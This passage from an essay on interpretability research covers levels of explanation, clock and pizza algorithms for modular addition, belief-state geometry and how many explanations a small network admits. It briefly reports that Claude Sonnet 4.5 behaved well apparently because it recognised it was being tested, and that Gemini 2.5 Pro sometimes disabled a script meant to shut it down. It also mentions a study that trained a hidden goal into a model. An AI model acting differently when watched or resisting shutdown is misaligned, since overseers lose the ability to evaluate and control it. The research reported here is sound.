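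The equality network has the same nested structure. "Compare a with b" is one step in its algorithm. One level down, two neurons each subtract one input from the other and replace negative results with zero. Below that, a chip carries out the subtraction. An engineer, a programmer and a psychologist would each be right to end their explanation at a different level.

Williams and colleagues object to what they call the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network divides into parts in a single correct way. They find it in Bereska and Gavves, who write of "true, disentangled features", and in Sharkey and colleagues' metaphor of carving networks at their joints. The assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. A larger sparse autoencoder often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a small autoencoder might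 have one feature for punctuation where a larger one has separate features for commas and full stops. Anyone looking for the network's true features has to work out which autoencoder is right. Williams and colleagues would ask which is more useful for controlling the model, predicting its behaviour on new inputs or detecting deception.

That answer is sensible when both dictionaries describe the network correctly. But Goodfire's study of GPT-2 Small raised the possibility that a transcoder had broken one general comparison of years into many special cases. Researchers can choose how finely to describe an operation, but their purposes do not determine which operations the network performs.

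Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" for two different things, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. The vehicle is the state inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what that state stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Vehicles affect one another and eventually produce the output, and their contents explain why. A researcher can therefore ask what a model represents separately from how it encodes and uses that content. On this view, representational and algorithmic explanations of the same state can answer different questions.

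### Levels that constrain each other

If each level had its own explanation and none could count against another, pluralism would make mistakes very hard to find. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask for explanations at several levels that researchers test against each other. They adapt an early version of Marr's levels, and illustrate it with how a language model might complete "The capital of France is":

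| Level | What it describes | Proposed account |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | What the system does, and why | Given a subject and a relation, supply the missing fact |
| Algorithm | The steps | Raise the scores of words linked to the subject and to the relation, combine the scores, choose the highest |
| Primitives | The basic representations and operations behind the steps | A memory of paired vectors, in which a key recognises a pattern and a value supplies associated information |
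| Implementation | The parts of the network involved | MLP layers, with keys in the first weight matrix and values in the second |

Suppose "France" adds 2 points each to Paris and Lyon, and "capital" adds 2 points each to Paris and Rome. Paris has the highest score, with 4 points, even though each word adds as many points to another city.

If the account is right, some vectors in the first weight matrix should respond strongly to "France", and their partners in the second should raise the scores of French places in general. If the partners raised only the score of Paris, the proposed algorithm would be wrong even if researchers had found the right layers. In the other direction, knowing the architecture can rule out a description of the task, because there are problems that a transformer cannot solve.

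Finding the right place in a network may be of little use without an account of the steps the network carries out. Vilas and colleagues cite Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that locating a fact in a GPT model's middle MLP layers did not mean that editing those layers would change the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misunderstood what the layers do because nobody had spelled out the whole procedure.

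The equality network is a simple case in which a fact about representation is enough to refute a claim about the algorithm. On inputs of 0 and 1, its answers are consistent with counting the 1s. But its first layer contains only zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), so the network does not count the 1s, because no later layer can distinguish a count of zero from a count of four.

Vilas and colleagues also want severe tests, meaning tests that would probably expose a proposed mechanism if it were wrong. Researchers can check whether a method is severe enough by trying it on a system whose design is already known.

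They draw a further lesson from neuroscience, where projects to map the brain's connections in detail delivered less than promised. Parts of the brain rarely match the steps of an algorithm one to one, and researchers had to make assumptions about function just to choose what to map. This is a fair warning to anyone who hopes to identify a network's parts before working out its algorithm. But the comparison is limited because networks are much easier to measure than brains.

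Vilas and colleagues support using several levels of explanation and several methods, but they blame many of the field's problems on its lack of a common conceptual framework, and they try to provide one. Their framework describes how explanations at different levels should inform each other, but it doesn't include a formula for translating one into another.

### Choosing methods by results

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published in December 2025, makes a more practical argument. The team had set out to reverse-engineer networks completely and was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a measurable "proxy task" that stands in for the problem, and tries the simplest methods first.

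Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better.

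A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. The team now says it learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

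In another case, the team could explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

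In later informal updates, Engels and his colleagues report that very simple AI agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. They also trace many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns from example answers. Tracing a property to a stage of training explains it without describing either a representation or an algorithm.

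Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and says researchers should judge it by its results on tasks. It claims that incomplete understanding is often sufficient, not that a unified framework is impossible. The Sonnet experiment is good evidence that incomplete understanding can be useful.

But the experiment also shows where more understanding would help. The direction the researchers subtracted might have included something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misaligned answers instead of revealing them. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but says that researchers need to check for it. Checking requires both kinds of explanation, because researchers have to find out what the direction represents and how later layers use it.

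One critic, the blogger Yogesh, says in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that deep scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what his theory would be useful for. The team agrees that part of the field should work this way, but its members disagree about how large that part should be.

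The objection that metrics replace understanding is weaker, because a proxy task can test understanding. In one study that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to find it. Still, a task like this compares methods by whether they find the goal, which doesn't require anyone to explain how the goal produces the model's behaviour.

### When two explanations conflict

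Pluralism is most plausible when explanations describe a network at different levels of detail. "The network compares the two pairs" and "the network computes these weighted sums" can both be true, because the first leaves out details that the second includes. The two explanations still have to agree where they overlap. The weighted sums give the wrong answer for very unequal pairs, so the claim that the network compares pairs should exclude those cases.

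Two explanations at the same level can also be compatible. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to link Dallas to Austin partly through a representation of Texas and partly through a direct connection. An explanation that covered only one of these routes would be true but incomplete. The two explanations conflict only if each is presented as the whole procedure, or if they predict different results from the same intervention.

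Physics offers an example of two explanations that differ in form and never conflict. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at distance x from its resting position and moving at velocity v. Lagrangian mechanics describes the weight by its position and velocity, and starts from the difference between its kinetic and potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx².

Its general rule says that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equals ∂L/∂x, where these symbols mean how quickly L changes with v and with x. Here that gives

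mass × acceleration = −kx.

Hamiltonian mechanics uses position and momentum, p = mv, and starts from the total energy:

H = p²/2m + ½kx².

The Hamiltonian method has two rules for a weight on a spring. The rate of change of the position x is ∂H/∂p, or p/m, and the rate of change of the momentum p is −∂H/∂x, or −kx. Replacing p with mv turns these into the Lagrangian equation. If the mass m is 1, the stiffness k is 4 and the weight is 3 units from its rest position, both methods give an acceleration of −12.

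Physicists use whichever version makes a problem easier. Philosophers disagree about whether the two versions are one theory, but no measurement of the weight could support one over the other, because anyone can translate a state from one description to the other and back.

Two descriptions of a network can be equivalent for every input but disagree when an experimenter intervenes on its neurons. In the equality network, which tests whether a and b match, one researcher might say that the first two neurons, h₁ and h₂, hold the amount by which a exceeds b and the amount by which b exceeds a. Another might say that together they hold one number, d = a − b. Each description can be recovered from the other for every input, because d = h₁ − h₂, h₁ = ReLU(d) and h₂ = ReLU(−d). But an experimenter could force both neurons to 1, which no input does. The second description then gives d = 0, meaning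 that a and b match, while the network classifies them as unmatched because it adds h₁ and h₂.

The Lagrangian example does not help with explanations that contradict each other. "The network compares pairs" and "the network counts 1s" predict the same output for every input of 0s and 1s, but they disagree about what happens between input and output. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one theory. Sometimes more evidence settles which theory is right, as examining the first layer does here. If no evidence could, researchers have to decide whether the theories are two versions of the same claim or whether the truth cannot be known.

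*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains what this means for realists, who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm. Even if they are right, they don't know which algorithm it is unless the evidence singles one out. Pluralists who call two explanations compatible also need evidence that both are true.

### Explanation as unification

Some philosophers think that explanations work by unifying facts. In 1974, Michael Friedman argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate facts that people have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had to accept several laws about how gases behave. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules allowed them to derive these laws from the laws of mechanics, leaving fewer facts unexplained.

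Philip Kitcher found problems with Friedman's way of counting facts and proposed an alternative in 1981. He looked for a small set of argument patterns that could account for many phenomena. The patterns must also restrict what can go into them, because a pattern such as "it happened because something made it happen" fits every event without explaining any.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn a related idea into a formula for interpretability:

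unification = expected value of log₂ [P(all observations together) ÷ product of P(each observation)],

where P is the probability that the explanation assigns. Suppose a researcher deletes each of a model's features with a probability of one half, then asks for the capitals of the states containing Dallas and Houston. One explanation says that both answers depend on a single Texas feature. It predicts that both will survive or both will fail, with a probability of 0.5 each, so its score is log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 1. Another explanation gives each answer a feature of its own. All four combinations then have a probability of 0.25, and the score is log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.25) = 0.

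The first explanation scores higher because it connects the two answers. It could still be false, and a single trial in which only one answer failed would refute it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat unification as one of several explanatory virtues, along with accuracy, simplicity and success on new data, and find that current methods often neglect it.

Friedman and Kitcher give good reasons to want one explanation for many facts about a network. A thousand attribution graphs with nothing in common would leave a great deal unexplained, even if each were correct. A theory that derived a network's algorithm from its representations would reduce the number of unexplained facts, but restating research methods such as ablation and steering in the same mathematics would not. The argument therefore supports the most demanding kind of unification much better than it supports a common language.

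### Comparing explanations without one framework

Gauderis and colleagues argue that, without a formal framework, nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine mechanistic explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid. Without agreed criteria, researchers can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences.

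Pluralists can reply that an explanation chosen for a purpose can still be wrong. Williams and colleagues expect explanations to support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If two teams disagree about what changing a neuron will do, they can change it and see, even if they describe the network in different terms. Vilas and colleagues' severe tests work the same way. On this view, researchers need to share a standard of evidence.

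Advocates of a formal framework have conceded part of the case for using several. Gauderis and colleagues accept that the quality of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals and abilities, and they let the interpreter choose which errors count. Their framework can compare explanations only after someone has made these choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of virtues has a similar gap, since different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently.

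The reply is less convincing when researchers need to combine explanations. Smith asks how a description of a model as deceptive relates to a description of its algorithm. Someone who wants to detect deception from a model's activations needs to know this, even with a good explanation at each level, because "deceptive" describes intentions and activations are only numbers.

Pluralists clearly reject one of the three kinds of unification, a common unit of analysis, if that means a single correct way to divide every network for every purpose. They don't object to a shared formal language. Williams and colleagues even cite causal abstraction in support of pluralism, because it lets high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network serve different goals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that causal abstraction needs other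 theoretical frameworks to complement it.

The pluralist case is compatible with a theory that predicts algorithms from representations. Vilas and colleagues' constraints between levels would be a modest start on such a theory, since they let findings about representations rule out some algorithms. Pluralists claim only that researchers can explain some things before they have one.

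## Does the form of a representation determine the algorithm?

Researchers understand a few networks well enough to check whether knowing how a network represents something lets them predict what the network does next. The simplest add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face. For example, 7 plus 8 is 3 modulo 12, because 15 is one full turn plus 3. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 on the clock.

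Small transformers trained on this task often arrange the numbers on circles without anyone telling them to. A transformer first turns each number into an embedding, a learned list of activations. In these networks, part of the embedding of a number a is the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network could add with such circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure the clock algorithm. It uses two identities from trigonometry:

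cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb,

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb.

For 7 and 8 these give 0 and 1, the point at 90 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this because the amount a head takes from each position depends on the input.

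Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer whose attention amounts were fixed, so that it could not multiply in this way. It still learned the task and still used circles. Its procedure, which they call the pizza algorithm, begins by averaging the two embeddings. The average for 7 and 8 is (−0.68, −0.68), at 225 degrees. The average for 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is (0.68, 0.68), at 45 degrees. These points are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its average on this line, and every other answer has its own line.

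The network therefore has to find the right line and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values do this, and pairs of ReLU neurons can compute them, as in the equality network. If the average is (x, y), the network can compute

|x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|) ÷ √2.

Both 7 and 8 and 1 and 2 give roughly (0, 0.97), in the same direction as the clock's result but slightly shorter. In general, the pizza algorithm's score for c is approximately

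|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle and is zero when they are opposite. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs average to the centre, so the network cannot distinguish their sums from this circle alone. A pizza network avoids this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

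### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues needed other tests. All their networks added modulo 59.

One test measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between a and b, as it should in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Distance irrelevance is the variation in score among pairs the same distance apart, divided by the overall variation. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. Another test compares the gradients of the score with respect to the two embeddings. A network that adds the embeddings treats them alike, so a small change to either should affect the score in the same way. The two gradients had a similarity of 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one.

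After all but one circle was removed from the embeddings, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b, as the pizza algorithm predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on distance. This is the strongest of the tests because it checks a prediction about which errors an intervention will cause.

The same circular embedding can serve two procedures, the pizza and the clock, and a network's architecture largely determined which one it learned. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched only when attention was closer to ordinary. Some networks seemed to use both, on different circles. Networks can also solve the task without a circular embedding. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved it had circular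 embeddings, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

The circle does rule out purely linear algorithms, because no weighted sum of two points on it gives the point at the sum of their angles. The form of the representation after the network combines the two numbers is much more informative. Zhong and colleagues prove that once a network has added the embeddings, any weighted sum of the result is zero when the two points are opposite each other on the circle. We could predict this weakness from knowing that the next layer holds the average of the embeddings, but not from the embeddings alone.

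### The argument that they are one algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out a more general procedure. They compare this procedure to a standard graph search method, which stays the same whether a programmer stores the points to visit in a queue or a linked list.

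The general procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits one problem about remainders into several smaller ones. Since 91 is 7 × 13, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the first remainder is 3, the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, the number is 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number in both lists is 10.

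Because 59 is prime, the theorem does not provide such a split. McCracken and colleagues replace the exact lists with groups of neighbours on a circle. One circle in Zhong's pizza network has 59 positions and places each number 17 positions after the previous one. Seven steps of 17 make 119, which is two full turns plus one position, so the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17. On another circle, each step is 3 positions, and the neighbours of 10 are 30 and 49. Again, only 10 is in both groups.

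In practice a neuron responds to a broad stretch of the circle, most strongly in the middle, so the network's procedure is closer to a vote. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes it as a vote in which each neuron is biased towards certain answers by its circle and its position on that circle. With enough variety among the neurons, these biases cancel out.

McCracken and colleagues tested their account on networks with one to four layers, including the architectures Zhong and colleagues had used. They could replace neurons with sums of simple waves in many of these networks without reducing accuracy. They also predicted that the number of circles a network needs would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found roughly that rate of growth. This is a success for an abstract description, because neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula predicts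 this growth. However, the definition of a group of neighbours is so loose that it allows any width short of the whole circle, so the evidence for the account comes mostly from the wave replacements and the number of circles.

Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim, in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, that the clock algorithm does not occur naturally in these architectures. They examined the inputs to the neurons just after attention, including in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and pizza networks from that work, the inputs for one circle formed a flat disc, with more than 99 per cent of their variation in two dimensions. Adding embeddings produces a disc, whereas the clock algorithm would produce a circle.

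Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that kept the two embeddings side by side. These networks produced a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with a separate point for every pair of positions on two circles. Adding the matching coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. The researchers conclude that all their networks compute the same map, from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes.

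That conclusion is weaker than it seems. Any network that starts from circular embeddings and gets the right answers must compute this map, because it must turn a pair of angles into their sum. Sharing the map therefore shows little more than that the networks solve the same task. The disc is the more important finding because it concerns how the networks get from the embeddings to the answer.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the two kinds of network still differed on average on both of Zhong's measures, especially the gradient test, although their scores overlapped. Some neurons in the ordinary transformers also responded to a + b itself, which requires some multiplication. The theorem that excludes the clock applies only if every neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, so it assumes there is no multiplication. These results are more consistent with a transformer that mostly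 adds but also multiplies a little than with one that never multiplies.

Later studies suggest that the answer depends on the kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a model that takes images representing a and b and generates the image for their sum. It finds the separate waves for a and b after attention, and their products in the next layer. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, higher than Zhong's clock network. This is strong evidence against the pizza algorithm, but it does not establish the clock, because these networks read a and b through separate weights, and the side-by-side networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also scored high.

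*Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that the clock formula explains 81 per cent of the variation in synthetic scores that follow the pizza formula exactly, and that the pizza formula fits clock scores equally well. A researcher who tried only one formula could easily get a good fit and wrongly conclude that the network uses that formula.

To explain why the circle appears, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that training pushes the embeddings into the plane that the network uses to choose its answer, where the best arrangement is an evenly spaced circle. But this derivation models a network that adds the embeddings, so it has to assume part of the algorithm to predict the form of the representation.

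### From a prediction task to a shape

Researchers who study belief-state geometry reverse the usual order by first working out what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of, then calculating the shape this information should have, and finally looking for that shape in a network.

For example, a simple data source might repeat three stages forever, producing a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each stage a probability of 1/3. If the next digit is 1, it came either from the second stage, which always produces a 1, or from the random stage, which does so half the time. The observer now gives probability 2/3 to the random stage coming next and 1/3 to the stage that produces a 0. If the following digit is also 1, it must have come from the random stage, so a 0 comes next.

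The general rule is

new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where η is the list of probabilities for the hidden stages, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of producing the symbol x while moving from one stage to another. With three stages, a belief is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Certainty about a stage is a corner, and complete ignorance is the centre.

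Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from a source called Mess3. The source has three hidden states and emits three symbols that only partly reveal the current state. The possible beliefs about that state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers recorded the 64 activations at the end of the transformer's final layer and fitted a linear map from them to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared clearly, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the shape did not come from the fitting method alone.

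They then tried a source that produces two random digits followed by a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Here several different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next digit. The network kept these beliefs distinct, even though predicting the next digit did not require it. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 per cent for distances between next-digit predictions. However, no single layer held the whole shape, and the researchers found it only by combining all the layers.

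This is an impressive prediction of form from a task, but it has limits. The evidence comes from a probe, a linear map fitted to activations, and Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-digit task perfectly without storing the beliefs in linear form. Good prediction therefore does not require the linear form, though training tends to produce it. Their sources also had at most five hidden states and three symbols. Natural language would have far more states than a network has activations, so the network would have to compress its beliefs in some way the theory does not yet specify.

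The shape also leaves the procedure open. The update rule works through the symbols one at a time, but an attention layer handles all the earlier symbols at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what a one-layer transformer does instead. They started from the optimal rule and allowed each earlier symbol to contribute only separately:

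constrained belief = starting belief + sum of the correction from each symbol seen so far.

Each correction is the change the observer would make after seeing that symbol alone. For Mess3, the corrections should shrink by a constant factor with each step back in the sequence. With the settings in the main example, this factor is 0.55, so a symbol two steps back counts for about 30 per cent as much as the current one.

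Attention in the trained network faded at almost exactly this rate, regardless of the symbols. The vectors it moved pointed towards the corners of a triangle, also as predicted. Just after attention, the activations formed a fractal clearly different from the ideal one, and the MLP then turned it into the ideal one. Someone who examined only the final layer would have found the right beliefs and could have wrongly concluded that the network updates them one symbol at a time.

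Of the cases so far, this comes closest to a theory that predicts representation and algorithm together. Its predictions require knowing the data source and the architecture, and nobody has a comparable description of a language model's data source.

The same beliefs can also take more than one form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to two agents that respond to each other. If the agents have 10 and 20 hidden states, a table of joint probabilities needs 200 entries. But the paper proves that if beliefs about the two agents start out independent, the table remains the product of two lists. A network can therefore store just the lists, in 30 numbers, without losing any information. It would need different operations to read the lists than to read the table.

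### Counting characters in a production model

The clearest example from a large language model is predicting line breaks. Much plain text has a maximum line length, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Suppose lines are at most 60 characters long and the current one has 52. A seven-letter word and the space before it just fit, but a nine-letter word has to go on the next line. The model has to count characters to predict this, because its input is chunks of text of different lengths rather than an image of the page.

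Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of activation space. Sparse features divide the curve into overlapping ranges of counts, with each feature active in one range. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which "character count" would have a single direction.

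The curve's bend helps an attention head detect matches. The head compares two positions by taking a dot product, which detects matches poorly when the values lie on a straight line. The product of 50 and 50 is 2,500, but the product of 50 and 60 is 3,000, so the mismatched pair scores higher. On a circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when they coincide. If the head first rotates one of the points, the product is highest when the two are a fixed distance apart.

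According to Gurnee and colleagues, Claude's attention heads similarly twist the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line's width, so that the result depends on how many characters are left. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. The researchers tested this account by changing activations, and also found character sequences that disrupt the count, much like visual illusions.

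In this case the two kinds of explanation depend on each other. The curve would be of little interest without the heads that twist it, and the twist would be hard to interpret without knowing what the curve represents. But Gurnee and colleagues worked out both the form and the procedure by studying the same model, rather than predicting one from the other.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests more directly how much the form matters. It fine-tunes a language model for line breaking in different ways. One version was trained on the task itself, and another was trained to represent character counts as an ideal helix, a circle stretched out along an axis. The second version matched the helix much better, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93 compared with 0.73, but its line breaks were off by an average of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for the first. Removing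 the helix's directions also made little difference at ordinary line widths, though errors grew on wider lines. The cleaner representation did not produce a better procedure, perhaps because the later layers had not learned to use it.

### How much "same algorithm" depends on the description

Each successful prediction of an algorithm relied on more than the shape of a representation. For modular addition, the prediction also used how freely attention could vary, and for Mess3 it used the fact that attention combines earlier symbols in parallel. A framework for predicting algorithms from representations therefore has to include the architecture, and it works better with representations from several successive layers than from one.

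It also has to state how detailed an algorithm it means to predict. The clock and the pizza count as the same at some levels and not at others:

| Description | Same for clock and pizza? |
|---|---|
| Gives the remainder of a + b | Yes |
| Uses several circles to narrow down the answer | Yes |
| Multiplies coordinates, or averages them and takes absolute values | No |
| Has these particular weights | No, and two pizza networks differ as well |

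In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between interpretations that apply to every network with a given architecture, whatever its weights, and interpretations that depend on the weights. Only the second kind explains what a particular network has learned. McCracken's general procedure is somewhere in between, since it depends on training but covers a wide range of trained networks.

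The disagreement between Zhong and McCracken is thus partly about which row of the table to call the "algorithm". Either choice is defensible, because each description makes predictions the other does not. McCracken's predicts how many circles a network will need for a larger modulus, and Zhong's predicts which sums will go wrong if the network loses a circle.

Interchange interventions do not determine the level either. If an experimenter copies the average from a pizza network's run on 1 and 2 into its run on 7 and 8, the point moves to the opposite side of the circle, but the answer is still 3. An algorithm with a single variable for a + b predicts this unchanged answer. It predicts the same for a clock network, where the corresponding point would stay in place. The experiment would therefore confirm the shared algorithm in both networks. To distinguish the networks, the researcher would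 have to propose an algorithm in which the distance between a and b also matters.

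## Does a network have one correct explanation?

Some disagreements, like the one over the clock and the pizza, may disappear once researchers agree on how detailed an explanation should be. Few researchers have checked whether a single correct explanation would then remain, but they often write as if it would, referring to "the circuit" for a task.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. A theory that predicts algorithms from representations needs something like this property, because if a network passes every test for many different algorithms, it is unclear which one the theory should predict.

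### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues chose networks so small that they could list almost all the candidate explanations. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is True when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is True.

An explanation in this study consists of a "where", which is a set of neurons and connections, and a "what", which is the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that the researchers assign to them. Two explanations conflict if they assign different algorithms to the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The researchers fixed the behaviour and the kind of simplification beforehand, so the conflicts could not come from explaining different things.

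They tried both of the usual strategies. The first finds a circuit and then interprets it. A circuit is perfect if it has no error, where

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit and the whole network give the same output.

The researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept the perfect ones. They then looked for readings of each. A reading assigns every neuron a logic gate and a threshold that converts its activations to 0 or 1, and it is consistent if the gates always agree with the converted activations.

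The second strategy starts from an algorithm. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and are at most three levels deep. The researchers picked two, tried assigning their gates to every group of neurons, and kept the mappings with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. They left out any mapping contained in another.

This network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each. The second strategy found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each of the two algorithms. Together, the two strategies produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of which conflict.

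Two different readings can fit all of a single neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron computes A + B, so that its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as true, and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Something similar happens in a circuit from another XOR network, for which Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings. In 12 of them, the circuit's first neuron means "not both" and its second means "neither", and in the other 12 these meanings are swapped.

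Part of this surplus comes from requiring every variable to be true or false. A neuron that computes A + B holds a count, which a variable with three values could describe without a threshold. But allowing more kinds of variable would also create more candidate explanations, so it's hard to say whether the total would fall.

Interventions narrow the choice considerably. In the second network, interpreting circuits produced 114,230 readings, whereas testing all 56 formulas with interchange interventions left four formulas and 12 mappings. Two of the four formulas differ only in which activations count as True. One combines "not both" with "at least one", and the other combines "both" with "neither" in the same neurons. The other differences are harder to dismiss. For example, even for a single formula, "at least one" could be in either of two neurons.

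### Larger networks and more tasks

Adding neurons made the problem much worse. The researchers repeated the searches on networks of different widths, which computed various gates, and counted the explanations of each network for which they found any:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median explanations, circuit first | Median explanations, algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

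The circuit-first counts are too low because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one reading.

Training a network on several gates at once had the opposite effect. With three neurons in each hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change from four to six. A network trained on more gates probably has fewer spare neurons that could support an alternative explanation. Language models perform many more tasks, which suggests fewer explanations, but they also have many more neurons, which suggests more.

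When the researchers continued training until the error was very small, the number of matching algorithms fell only modestly. They also found several explanations for networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, so having more than one explanation does not depend on training.

To test more realistic data, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It had two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They could not search all of it, but the small network formed by its last layers had 3,209 perfect circuits. Any perfect circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 if it has any. This shows that the problem also occurs beyond logic gates with four possible inputs. It is weaker evidence about larger networks, since the part they searched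 was as small as the XOR network.

Preferring simpler or sparser explanations did not narrow them to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think stricter criteria might help, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could instead accept several explanations, as pluralists do.

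### Different circuits for the same job

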